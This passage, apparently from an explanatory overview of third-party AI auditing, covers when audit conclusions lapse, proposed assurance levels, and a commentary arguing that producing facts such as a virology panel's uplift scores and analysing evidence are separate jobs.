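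An audit's conclusions would also lapse when the facts behind them changed, for example after a major update to the model. The levels are a nonbinding proposal, and there is no evidence yet on whether they help readers judge how far to trust an audit.

*notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, an online commentary, objects that the auditing paper and others combine two different jobs, producing facts and analysing evidence. It argues that people who are good at one may be poor at the other, and that there is little reason for the same organisation to do both.

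This distinction matters for outside specialists. A virology panel produces a fact, such as a median uplift score of 2, which an auditor weighs with the other evidence. The auditor might see far more of the lab's private information than the virologists did, and still rely on scores from people who didn't know which safeguards were on or what a 2 would mean for the release. An auditor working at AAL-2 could check this by reading the panel's contracts and instructions and asking its members what they knew when they gave their scores.
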